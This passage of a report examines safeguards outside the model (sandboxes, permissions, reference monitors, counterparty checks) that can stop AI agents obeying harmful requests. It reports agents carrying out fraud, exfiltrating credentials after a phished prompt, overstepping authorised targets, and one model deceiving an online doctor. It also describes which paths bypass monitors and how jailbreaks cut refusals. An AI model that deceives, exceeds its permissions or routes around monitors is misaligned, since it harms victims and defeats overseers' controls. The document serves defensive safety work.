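# Safeguards outside the model that block harmful actions by compliant AI agents

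## Compliant agents and the safeguards placed around them

An AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the programmer Simon Willison puts it. Software runs a language model repeatedly, and the model calls tools, sees the result of each call and chooses the next step. Agents write and run code, handle e-mail and approve purchases, and they can use the same abilities to do harm. The usual first defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. External safeguards are the defences that remain when the model does not refuse. They consist of limits on what the agent can reach, programs and people that check its actions, and checks that businesses such as banks and shops make independently.

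### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a programmer asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as running the command that prints the README. The model cannot run that command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One instruction can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

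A model affects the world only through other software. Its tool call passes through the harness, the tool and usually a network before it takes effect. Often the action must also pass through a counterparty, an outside party such as a bank, shop or platform. A control can be placed at any of these points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it.

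The developer trains and serves the model, the operator builds and runs the agent, and the user gives the agent instructions. One person can fill several of these roles. Codex CLI is open source, and Bolin notes that its users can connect it to any model service with a compatible interface, so the model's developer may have no part in building or controlling the harness.

### What makes a safeguard external

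A compliant agent is one whose model attempts whatever its user asks, harmful or not. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from four other countries, gives an example. A company gives an agent write access across its file systems so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

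Developers are working to make models comply with harmful requests less often. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to help commit fraud or plan violence. Assuming that an agent complies sets aside such gains, and the question of how often real models comply, in order to examine what else could block a harmful action.

An external safeguard is a control that can stop an action without relying on the acting model to refuse. A control meets this definition if it could still stop the action when the model is replaced with one that attempts everything and the rest of the system stays the same. In the firewall example, a rule that gives the agent no write access to logs, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, would meet the definition, but an instruction to respect the logs would not.

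The main families are these:

- **Permissions** settle which tools, files and accounts the agent may use. Least privilege is the rule that it gets only the access its task needs.
- **Sandboxes and egress controls** confine the agent's programs to a closed-off environment and limit the outside addresses to which they may send data.
- **Classifiers** are separate models or probes that score requests or outputs as harmful and can block them.
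- **Action monitors** are separate programs or models that judge the agent's proposed or completed actions.
- **Transaction limits** cap how much money the agent can move, how often, or to whom.
- **Human approval** holds an action back until a person agrees to it.
- **Counterparty checks** are those that the bank, shop or platform at the other end carries out.

Refusal training is a clear example of an internal control. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and buys things on a user's behalf, to refuse certain financial tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model correctly refused 97% of requests for disallowed activities such as gambling, and 89% of requests for high-stakes ones such as account transfers. Newer models may have different refusal rates, but a compliant agent by definition refuses nothing.

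A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, is also internal, since it works only if the model follows it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, advises against using one as a security control. Codex uses both internal and external safeguards. Its harness adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox and tells the model when to ask for permission. The message is internal, but the sandbox is external because it would confine the model even without the message.

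A model trained to ask before acting is harder to place, because from the user's chair it looks just like an approval step. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent model to request confirmation before it finalised a purchase or sent an e-mail. In the company's tests the model asked in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of those where it was completing a financial transaction. That is a good record, but the pause happens only because the model decides to pause, so the safeguard is internal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with a different arrangement. As Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes it, the software allowed the agent to read files and required the user's approval for writing, for shell commands and for network access. There the harness does the pausing, and the model has no vote. (Whether the user is the right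 person to ask is another question.)

A probe counts as an external safeguard, even though it reads the model's internal state, because it works without the model's cooperation, which is what matters when a model will not refuse. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and estimate whether something harmful is under way. If the score is high, the surrounding system can cut off the output. This works only if the activations carry a readable trace of the harm. The industry has not settled how to classify such tools. Anthropic puts classifiers and probes in its model layer, with system prompts and training, on the ground that all of these only shift what an agent tends to do and none sets a hard limit. That grouping is useful for someone who wants to know which defences can miss. The Frontier Model Forum instead lists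 classifiers that read activations among the controls on the system around the model.

The last borderline case is a second model that acts as judge. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate model reviews the riskier tool calls before the harness executes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the tool calls but none of the acting model's own prose, so that the acting model cannot persuade it to approve a call. This is an external safeguard because the judge can block a call even when the acting model is willing to make it. But it still depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. In auto mode, that judgement is largely about whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tried a version that received only the tool calls, found that it blocked things users had plainly asked for, and did not adopt it. That was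 surely the right decision for honest users, but checking for authorisation may not stop a harmful action that a dishonest user has requested.

### Four sources of harm

A safeguard built against one source of harm may do little against another, as auto mode's question about authorisation suggests. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse covers two very different kinds of user, so it is better to count four sources of harm.

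A compliant agent can cause harm when a malicious user deliberately asks for it, or when a careless user words a legitimate request badly or orders a destructive command without understanding it. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, notes that an unclear or badly worded request can lead to dangerous actions even when no adversary is involved.

In the third case, an outsider hijacks the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the agent will read, and the model treats them as orders. The user may not know this has happened.

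In the fourth case, the agent does harm that nobody asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Developers now test for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

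Safeguards can judge an agent's actions against what the user really wants when the user is careless, or when the agent has been hijacked or is overreaching. An action that departs from the user's wishes is suspect, and asking the user will often settle the matter. This standard fails when the user is malicious, because the harmful action is what the user wants and the user will confirm it.

Most agent security was built for the other three sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) collected 78 papers on prompt injection alone, covering attacks and defences up to October 2025. These defences tend to assume explicitly that the user is honest. *PlanGuard* (2026) treats the user's instruction as "the absolute root of trust", and *CommandSans* (2025) assumes that users have no interest in harming the system. Auto mode's threat model lists four reasons why an agent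 might take a dangerous action (overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model), but does not include a user who wants the damage. Willison named two worries when he wrote about agent safety in August 2026, accidental damage and prompt injection.

Some institutions deliberately separate agent security from the misuse of agents. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, sought public advice on securing agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), but excluded feedback on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it covers in separate guidance. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats malicious actors who use agents to attack others as a separate problem from agentic security. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that published advice on "agent security" often offers little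 help against malicious users.

When developers do address malicious users, they rely on the model. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives equal weight to threats from users and threats from tools, and its remedy is training. The summary of risks in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent lists six mitigations against prompt injection but only two against a user who asks for something harmful: refusal training and a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention. Watch mode is external to the model, but it relies on supervision by the user who wants the harm done. The card later mentions blocked websites and the review of accounts for abuse, which do not depend on the user's good faith.

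A harmful instruction can reach an agent through a user who means no harm. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher phished an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request looked the same to the agent as it would have if the employee had been malicious. Anthropic concluded that defences based on the user's intent had nothing anomalous to detect, and that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely egress controls to block the transfer and file boundaries to keep the credentials out of reach.

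The same finding gives some grounds for hope, because a limit on the environment works whatever the motive behind an action. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no attacker, inventive model or user can extract them from it. So a tool designed to stop hijackers may also constrain a malicious user, provided it checks actions against a rule that the user cannot change.

### Three cases

Three cases provide concrete examples of harmful actions for each family of safeguards to stop. In all three, the agent is compliant and the user knows exactly what they are doing.

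**Case A (sham supplier).** An employee tells the company's payment agent to pay an invoice from a supplier that exists only on paper. The employer is both the victim and the operator that decided what the agent could access. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, except that the attacker is an outsider who gets in through a compromised tool. A procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts approves improper payments without setting off an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

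In **Case B, the break-in**, a customer directs a coding agent to break into another organisation's network. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every prompt and sends back every tool call. The customer runs the harness on their own machine and so is both user and operator. The victim has no connection to the customer or the developer. NIST's request set aside this kind of misuse.

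**Case C is a self-run agent.** Someone downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to use, and runs it on their own devices with a harness of their choosing. They have it send scam messages and buy regulated goods. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse purchases of regulated goods, but that training doesn't affect other developers' models. The user controls the weights and the harness, and no AI company sees the prompts. But the messages still have to cross a phone network or messaging platform, and the purchases still need a seller and a way to pay.

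## How often agents carry out harmful instructions

Some agents attempt nearly everything a user asks. Others refuse most openly harmful requests but will carry out a fraud that looks like ordinary office work. No single compliance rate describes both, and published rates also depend on the harness, how researchers identify refusals and what they count as harm.

### People refuse dishonest orders more often than models do

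*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much easier it is to find a willing accomplice for fraud when the accomplice is a machine rather than a person. Its 13 experiments used two tasks that tempt people to cheat. In the first, a participant watches ten die rolls in private and reports each result, earning from one US cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. In the second, a participant earns income and declares it, and 35% of the declared amount goes to the Red Cross as a tax.

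For the die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions telling an agent how to report the result. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to four language models. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In the tax task, the models obeyed about 60% of such instructions. Human agents obeyed about 25 to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The wording of the instructions does not explain the difference, because models also cheated on die-roll instructions written for people, and many people refused instructions written for models.

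The experiments also showed that people ask for more cheating when they can avoid spelling it out. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Such a vague goal also contains very little that a safeguard could flag by reading the instructions.

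The stakes were a few cents and AI companies have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The human comparison is still useful. In the sham-supplier case (Case A), an employee would once have needed a colleague in accounts to process the invoice, and that colleague might well have refused. If a company gives the colleague's job to an agent, it may lose that check, which it never listed as a safeguard.

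### AgentHarm and its newest scores

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested plainly criminal requests, which are more serious than misreporting a die roll. They wrote 110 tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded these to 440 by varying how much detail and help each one gave. One task asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport by e-mail. The tools are simulated, so the search tool returns prepared results and no e-mails are actually sent.

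The benchmark measures a harm score and a refusal rate. A grading script calculates the harm score by checking whether the agent called the right tools, in the right order and with the right details, and it awards partial credit. A separate model reads the agent's messages to identify refusals. With no attempt to trick the models, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%.

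The researchers then added a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7% and its harm score rose to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, it performed as well as it did on harmless versions of the same tasks. Refusal rates can fall sharply when a user tries to lower them, which is a good reason to plan for compliant agents even where a model usually refuses plain requests.

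These models are obsolete, and xAI is one of the few developers that publish AgentHarm scores for newer ones. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an answer rate of 14% with reasoning on and 4% with it off. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives a violation rate of 30% without jailbreaks. If the two rates measure the same thing, the newer model is less safe on this benchmark. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20's violation rate on xAI's own set of harmful requests rounded to zero. The two sets of requests differ, but the contrast suggests that good behaviour in chat is weak evidence about behaviour with tools. xAI says it plans to explore real-time safety monitoring, which could serve as an external safeguard.

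Some of the refusals recorded in AgentHarm may also be weaker evidence of safety than they appear. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals of AgentHarm prompts by the reason the model gave, and in some the only reason was the lack of a necessary tool. Such a refusal does not show whether the model would refuse if it had the tool.

### Why a prohibition in the prompt is not an external safeguard

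Köbis and colleagues tested whether telling models not to cheat reduces cheating. They tried three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a task-specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. Each appeared either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instruction. The messages reduced full cheating overall, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's instruction. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six arrangements, but the messages had less effect on the three newer models. In the tax task, the task-specific reminder had no clear effect when it was in the system prompt. The researchers found the results discouraging because the most effective approach requires someone to foresee each form of cheating and write a ban for it.

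In AgentHarm, models told to refuse harmful requests also differed in how often they did so. The instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. When the researchers added the jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused no requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavior Beyond Text* that safety reminders also narrowed but did not close the gap between refusing in words and refusing in action.

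An operator may as well include such a message, since it is easy to add and often helps. But like any system prompt, it is an internal control, and a compliant agent will ignore it. The same message can stop one model and barely affect another, whereas a payment system with a transfer limit blocks any transfer above it, whichever model requests it.

Whether an agent carries out harmful instructions also depends on who writes its system prompt. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 carried out fewer AgentHarm tasks when its system prompt contained a refusal policy. Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely, including when they encourage misuse. In xAI's automated audit, it cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% either way. Closer obedience to the system prompt therefore helps both honest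 operators who prohibit harm and malicious users who run the harness and write the prompt themselves, as in the break-in (Case B) and the self-run agent (Case C).

### Phone agents on real apps

AgentHarm uses imitation tools, so it doesn't show whether agents can do harm through real services. In June 2026, Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, using agents that operate a phone. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as tapping or typing. These agents can use any installed app, including apps that offer no interface for outside software.

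The researchers counted an instruction as misuse if carrying it out would violate one of six Chinese laws and administrative regulations. They drew 144 cases from 34 official disclosures of real violations. They combined these cases with the functions of 27 popular apps, used a language model to generate 2,400 candidate instructions, and kept 1,381 after reviewing them by hand. The instructions are in plain language, with no jailbreaks.

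The researchers ran three tests. In the single-step test, the agent received each of the 1,381 instructions with a picture of the phone's home screen, and the researchers recorded whether it refused at once. In the trajectory test, which used 144 instructions, the agent saw the screens from a person's earlier run and had to predict the right action at every step. In the third test, five agents attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone, with up to 30 steps per task.

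| Agent's model | Availability | Refused at first step (1,381 instructions) | Completed on a phone (50 tasks) | Refused on a phone (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | Open | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Commercial | 4.4% | 86% | 14% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | Commercial | 7.5% | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-medium | Commercial | 37.9% | 6% | 76% |

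The five agents completed 68.8% of the phone tasks on average. That average describes none of them well, and it depends heavily on which models the researchers picked. Without GPT-5.4-medium, it would be 84.5%. The commercial models refused more often over a whole task than at the first step, so some of their refusals came only after the task had started. A safety reminder in the system prompt raised Seed-2.0-Pro's refusals in the trajectory test from 8.3% to 27.8%, but had no effect on AutoGLM-Phone or GUI-Owl.

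The trajectory test covered more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks and refused 15.3%, while Qwen3.5-Plus completed 53.5% and refused 2.8%. These completion rates are probably too low because the test accepts only one route through each app. In 113 of 250 comparisons, an agent that had succeeded on the phone failed the trajectory version without refusing. The two tests agreed about 90% of the time on whether an agent refused.

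**Overt and covert tasks.** Sun and colleagues call a task overt when the instruction itself names something harmful, such as a threat, an insult or a controlled substance. A covert task asks for something that looks normal, such as sending a message or writing a review, but its content and purpose make it a violation. Most of the commercial models reacted mainly to overt tasks. At the first step, Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% of harassment tasks and 2.8% of fraud tasks, and Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% and 1.4%. GPT-5.4-medium was the exception, refusing 51.3% and 41.7%.

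Fraud was also the category in which almost every agent completed the most tasks in the trajectory test, up to 68% for GUI-Owl. Many scams need only a message or a posted phone number, which agents handle easily. Agents failed more often at reporting a competitor or placing fake orders, which take more steps through menus. Those failures reflect a lack of skill, so they are not a reliable safeguard as models improve.

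Some tasks cause harm only through repetition. A single like or complaint about a post is harmless, but thousands of likes can fake a product's popularity, and mass complaints can be used to attack a rival. A safeguard that examines each action separately has no reason to block any of them. To detect the harm, a safeguard must count actions over time, and across accounts if the user has spread them out.

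The study shows that agents will begin such campaigns, but not that they can sustain them, because the researchers counted a bulk task as complete after two relevant actions. Still, using an agent looks economical for the user. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task on average and runs on a single consumer graphics card, while the researchers needed 78 seconds to do the phone tasks by hand. Gemini-3.1-Pro took more than five minutes and cost about 21 cents per task.

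### What the phone study counted as completed harm

Some of what the study counts as misuse is lawful in many other countries, including promoting views against marriage or childbearing, flaunting wealth, encouraging people to opt out of hard work, and politically sensitive speech. An agent that posts such opinions for its user may be doing nothing wrong by local standards, so the overall refusal rates may make the models look worse than a reader elsewhere would judge them. The category that contains most of these opinions makes up 11.6% of the 144 cases. Differences in national standards can't explain the results for fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere.

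A task counted as "completed" is usually one in which the agent attempted the last step. A reviewer had to approve each action before the phone carried it out. The reviewer recorded but held back any action that would have caused the harm itself, such as tapping "send" on an abusive comment. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the app would have rejected the message, or whether the platform would have removed it or suspended the account afterwards.

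That seems to conflict with the paper's most striking claim, that agents bought and paid for dangerous materials, but those purchases come from a separate case study, in which the shop did charge the account. According to the paper, every action in its phone experiments needed a reviewer's approval, so the reviewers presumably allowed these payments. The phone also had password-free payment switched on, so the payment app did not ask for the user's password, as it otherwise would have.

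In the case study, the user asked for combinations of products that can yield toxic or explosive substances. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-medium and Gemini-3.1-Pro did not refuse at any step, even though GPT-5.4-medium refused 76% of the 50 phone tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 also deceived an online doctor to obtain a prescription. The paper gives no success rate for these purchases, so the case study shows that agents can make them but not how often they do.

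### Differences by model and by task

Small open models come closest to the compliant agent. The small ones in the phone study refused none of the instructions in any test they took. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found the same on a desktop computer, with 300 tasks in which the instruction is innocent and the danger lies in what the agent meets or produces along the way. None of the open-source agents explicitly refused a single task, including one with 72 billion parameters, and they did harm in more than 90% of tasks. (The study ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run was.)

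The behaviour of commercial models depends much more on how the harm is presented. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 73% of tasks, but much less often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be explicitly malicious. The rate rose to 92.7% in a system that splits a task among several agents, because each piece looked innocent without the rest. This is a structural weakness of relying on refusal, since a model can only refuse what it can recognise as harmful from the part of the task it sees.

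Results from late 2026 are better for some commercial models. *SEAM* (November 2026) tested agents on tasks whose harm is apparent only from what is on the screen. The five proprietary configurations carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of tasks. The open-weight models and some API models that the paper calls flagships did so in 17.5% to 51.9% of tasks when they reasoned first and in 70.9% to 91.6% when they did not. Part of the proprietary models' advantage came from completing fewer tasks overall. Three of the five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks, while nearly all the other models completed more than 90%.

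Developers report the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and completing legitimate ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its cyber tests of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of harmful biology tasks in outside tests and completed 64.8% of routine ones, making it the only model in the comparison to exceed 50% on both. New releases do not always improve on earlier ones. In September Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

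A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model does harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of harmful requests but gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%. The harness can also change how often a model refuses and how often it does harm. Under an automated attack that keeps rewording the request, GPT-5.5 on its own refused 80% of the time and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. Inside two chemistry harnesses, its refusals fell to 6% and 8%, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time in both. One of those harnesses made the older GPT-5.2 safer. The refusal rate a developer reports for a bare model may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent that someone else has built on it will behave.

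The user of the self-run agent in Case C can choose a model that never refuses, so it is realistic to assume full compliance. Refusal is most likely in the break-in of Case B, because the request is overt and the model's commercial developer trains it to refuse such requests, though a determined user may still overcome that training. Paying the sham supplier in Case A is a covert task. Payment agents are routinely asked to pay invoices, so even a model with excellent refusal training has no reason to decline unless something in the records shows that the supplier is fake.

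## Where a safeguard sits and whom it binds

An external safeguard can stop a malicious user only if the user cannot switch it off and the harmful action passes through it. Even an excellent fraud detector fails if the fraudster can uninstall it or if the payment takes a route the detector does not cover.

### Who controls each layer

An agent's action depends on up to five layers: the service that runs the model, the harness, the machine the harness runs on, the account that gives the user access to the agent or the model, and the counterparty. Whoever controls a layer can usually remove a safeguard there.

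| Layer | Case A: sham supplier | Case B: break-in | Case C: self-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer | Developer | User |
| Harness | Employer | User | User |
| Machine | Employer | User | User |
| Account | Employer | Developer | No account with an AI company |
| Counterparty | Bank | Victim's network | Phone network, platform, seller, payment provider |

In Case A, the employee controls none of the layers and can only write instructions. The employer can therefore set limits that the employee cannot lift, as long as the employer keeps control of the layers. If the employee who submits the fraudulent invoice also administers the payment agent, that employee can change the limits.

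Coding agents are a useful example of keeping control because they often run on an employee's own laptop. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, an organisation can deploy a settings file for Claude Code that overrides the employee's settings, except in a few cases where the employee's stricter value still applies. The sample file blocks two file reads, turns off the mode that bypasses permissions and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules the employee has written. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of setting for Codex. Users can change "managed defaults" during a session, though Codex restores them the next time it starts. Only "requirements" meet the first condition, because users cannot override them.

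Where the organisation stores its policy also matters. On Windows, Claude Code can read a policy from a part of the system registry that the user can edit, so it gives that source the lowest priority and ignores it whenever an administrator's policy is present. These arrangements bind an employee with an ordinary account on a managed laptop, but not someone with full control of the machine, because the program that applies the policy runs on that machine and is under their control too.

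That is the customer's position in Case B. The customer controls both the harness and the machine, so they can remove any permission prompt or sandbox there. The developer still controls the model service and the customer's account. It can screen each prompt, withhold an answer or close the account, but it cannot take back a tool call it has already returned. The victim controls the network under attack.

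The developer would control more of the safeguards if it ran the agent itself. In the claude.ai chat product, Anthropic runs the code Claude writes in a container on its own servers, and the user cannot remove that isolation. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses which folders to expose, although a company's administrators can restrict the choice. The two products may isolate code equally well, but the user controls the machine that Cowork runs on.

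In Case C, the user has everything except the counterparty. Sun and colleagues spell this out in the threat model of their phone study. Someone who uses a commercial model supplies the instruction and controls the software that performs the taps on the phone. Someone who runs open weights also controls the model, its system prompt and its outputs. Either way, the apps on the phone treat the agent as an ordinary user with ordinary rights. Open weights give the user no extra power over the messaging platform, the shop or the payment service, so their checks are the only external safeguards left. (The user could install others, but would have no reason to keep them.)

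The same sandbox can be mandatory in one case and optional in another, so a claim that a safeguard "prevents" an action is incomplete unless it specifies who cannot turn the safeguard off.

### The reference monitor

Malicious users were a problem in computer security long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Until then, the main defence had been a barrier around the system and all its users, which could not stop someone with legitimate access from writing programs to get at other people's data.

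The proposed answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read", "write" or "execute".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

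- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security system and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A commercial operating system of the time, GCOS III, failed on all three. Several test break-ins had succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof. Its hardware kept each user's program inside that program's own area of memory. But when a program asked the operating system to do something, such as read a file, the operating system acted on the user's behalf with the memory check suspended. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The firewall-log example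 from the Australian Signals Directorate is similar, because the insider had no right to delete the logs but the agent acting for him did.

Recent designs apply the idea to agents. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents ARM, a monitor placed between the model's client and the server that provides its tools. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot edit its rules. It meets the "always invoked" requirement only if tool calls have no other route to the server. *Agenra* (2026) addresses compliant agents more directly, because its monitor is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. Its default checks run on a core written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs about a program. Someone must still protect the monitor, and its path to the tools, from modification.

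Both designs defend against the agent but do not specify who installs and runs the monitor. Anderson did not specify this either, and assumed that the system always correctly identified its users and that guards and locks protected the hardware. An employer can meet those assumptions in Case A. In the other two cases the user owns the hardware, so a monitor on it is not tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, however well it is built.

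A short program that compares a payment with a limit meets the size requirement because people can analyse it. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model completely, so a model acting as judge, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, does not meet it. Such a model may be a useful safeguard, but it gives none of the assurance that Anderson wanted.

### Which actions reach a checkpoint

Researchers can test ARM's assumption that there is no other route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect, such as a changed file or a network connection. It then identifies eight placements for a control, including no control, and shows which paths each placement would check.

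A gateway is a program that sits between the harness and the tool servers and inspects the requests between them. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files, start other programs or use the network.

| Where the control sits | Paths always checked (of 15) | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Full content of tool requests |
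| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | Full content of tool requests |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tool servers | 3 | Full content of tool requests |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session, plus full content of HTTP tool requests |
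| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The counts leave out paths that a control checks only in some deployments. Blocking direct connections closes off one path altogether, but it doesn't add to the gateway's count because a blocked action never reaches the gateway's policy.

Safeguards that cover more actions have less information about each one. A gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the details of the call, but most actions do not pass through it. The kernel handles nearly all of them, but its records have no message content and do not show which tool or session an operation belongs to. They also mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. For the payment agent in Case A, a gateway could read the payee and the amount, while a kernel record might show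 only that a process had connected to the payment server.

Five of the 15 paths cross no checkpoint below the kernel, meaning none at the gateway or in the harness. Controls at those two points miss these paths because the effect occurs outside the exchange they inspect, sometimes after it has ended. Adding a second control of the same kind does not cover them. For example, harness permissions already check five other paths, and a gateway in front of the HTTP tool servers gives more information about one of those, the calls to the servers, but does not check any additional path.

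The unchecked paths may matter little for an honest agent, which will mostly use the ordinary tool channel, but a compliant agent will use whatever path its user asks for. Whether the gaps matter in practice depends on what else the agent can reach, and therefore on least privilege and isolation. The one path that a kernel control can never check is harmless by itself, because its effect stays in the harness's memory.

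Toyoda and colleagues also tested their predictions by replaying the same 15 actions through a real harness under each placement, with no model involved. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. If the sensor recorded an action but the control had no record of a decision on it, the action had bypassed the control. This is a much better test than relying on the control's own log, which doesn't include actions the control missed.

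The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results matched the predictions for those four. The figures for the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. The list of paths is also a judgement and may be incomplete. The researchers and two AI models proposed candidates separately, then agreed on a final version.

With harness permissions and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel placement did far worse than its 13 paths would suggest. ActPlane, the only kernel-level control in the survey of existing products, checked seven actions, blocked one of them and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls because it did not use the points in the kernel where it could have intervened in them. It also missed one network action that fell into a documented gap. Together, the two sets of controls would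 have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

"Checked" means only that the action reached a point where a control could make a decision. The control may have lacked a sensible rule, or its decision may have been wrong. Toyoda and colleagues did not test whether any of these controls stops an attacker.

The position with the best coverage is available to the fewest people. A kernel control has to run on the same machine as the agent, so the employer in Case A can install one, but the developer in Case B cannot. Counterparties are better placed to control actions that go through their own services. A bank can block a payment whatever path the instruction took through the company's software, because only the bank can move the money.

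### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even if the user cannot disable a monitor and every action passes through it, there are rules it cannot enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules are unenforceable for mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are of this type.

Write σ for a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and P(σ) for the statement that the run is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

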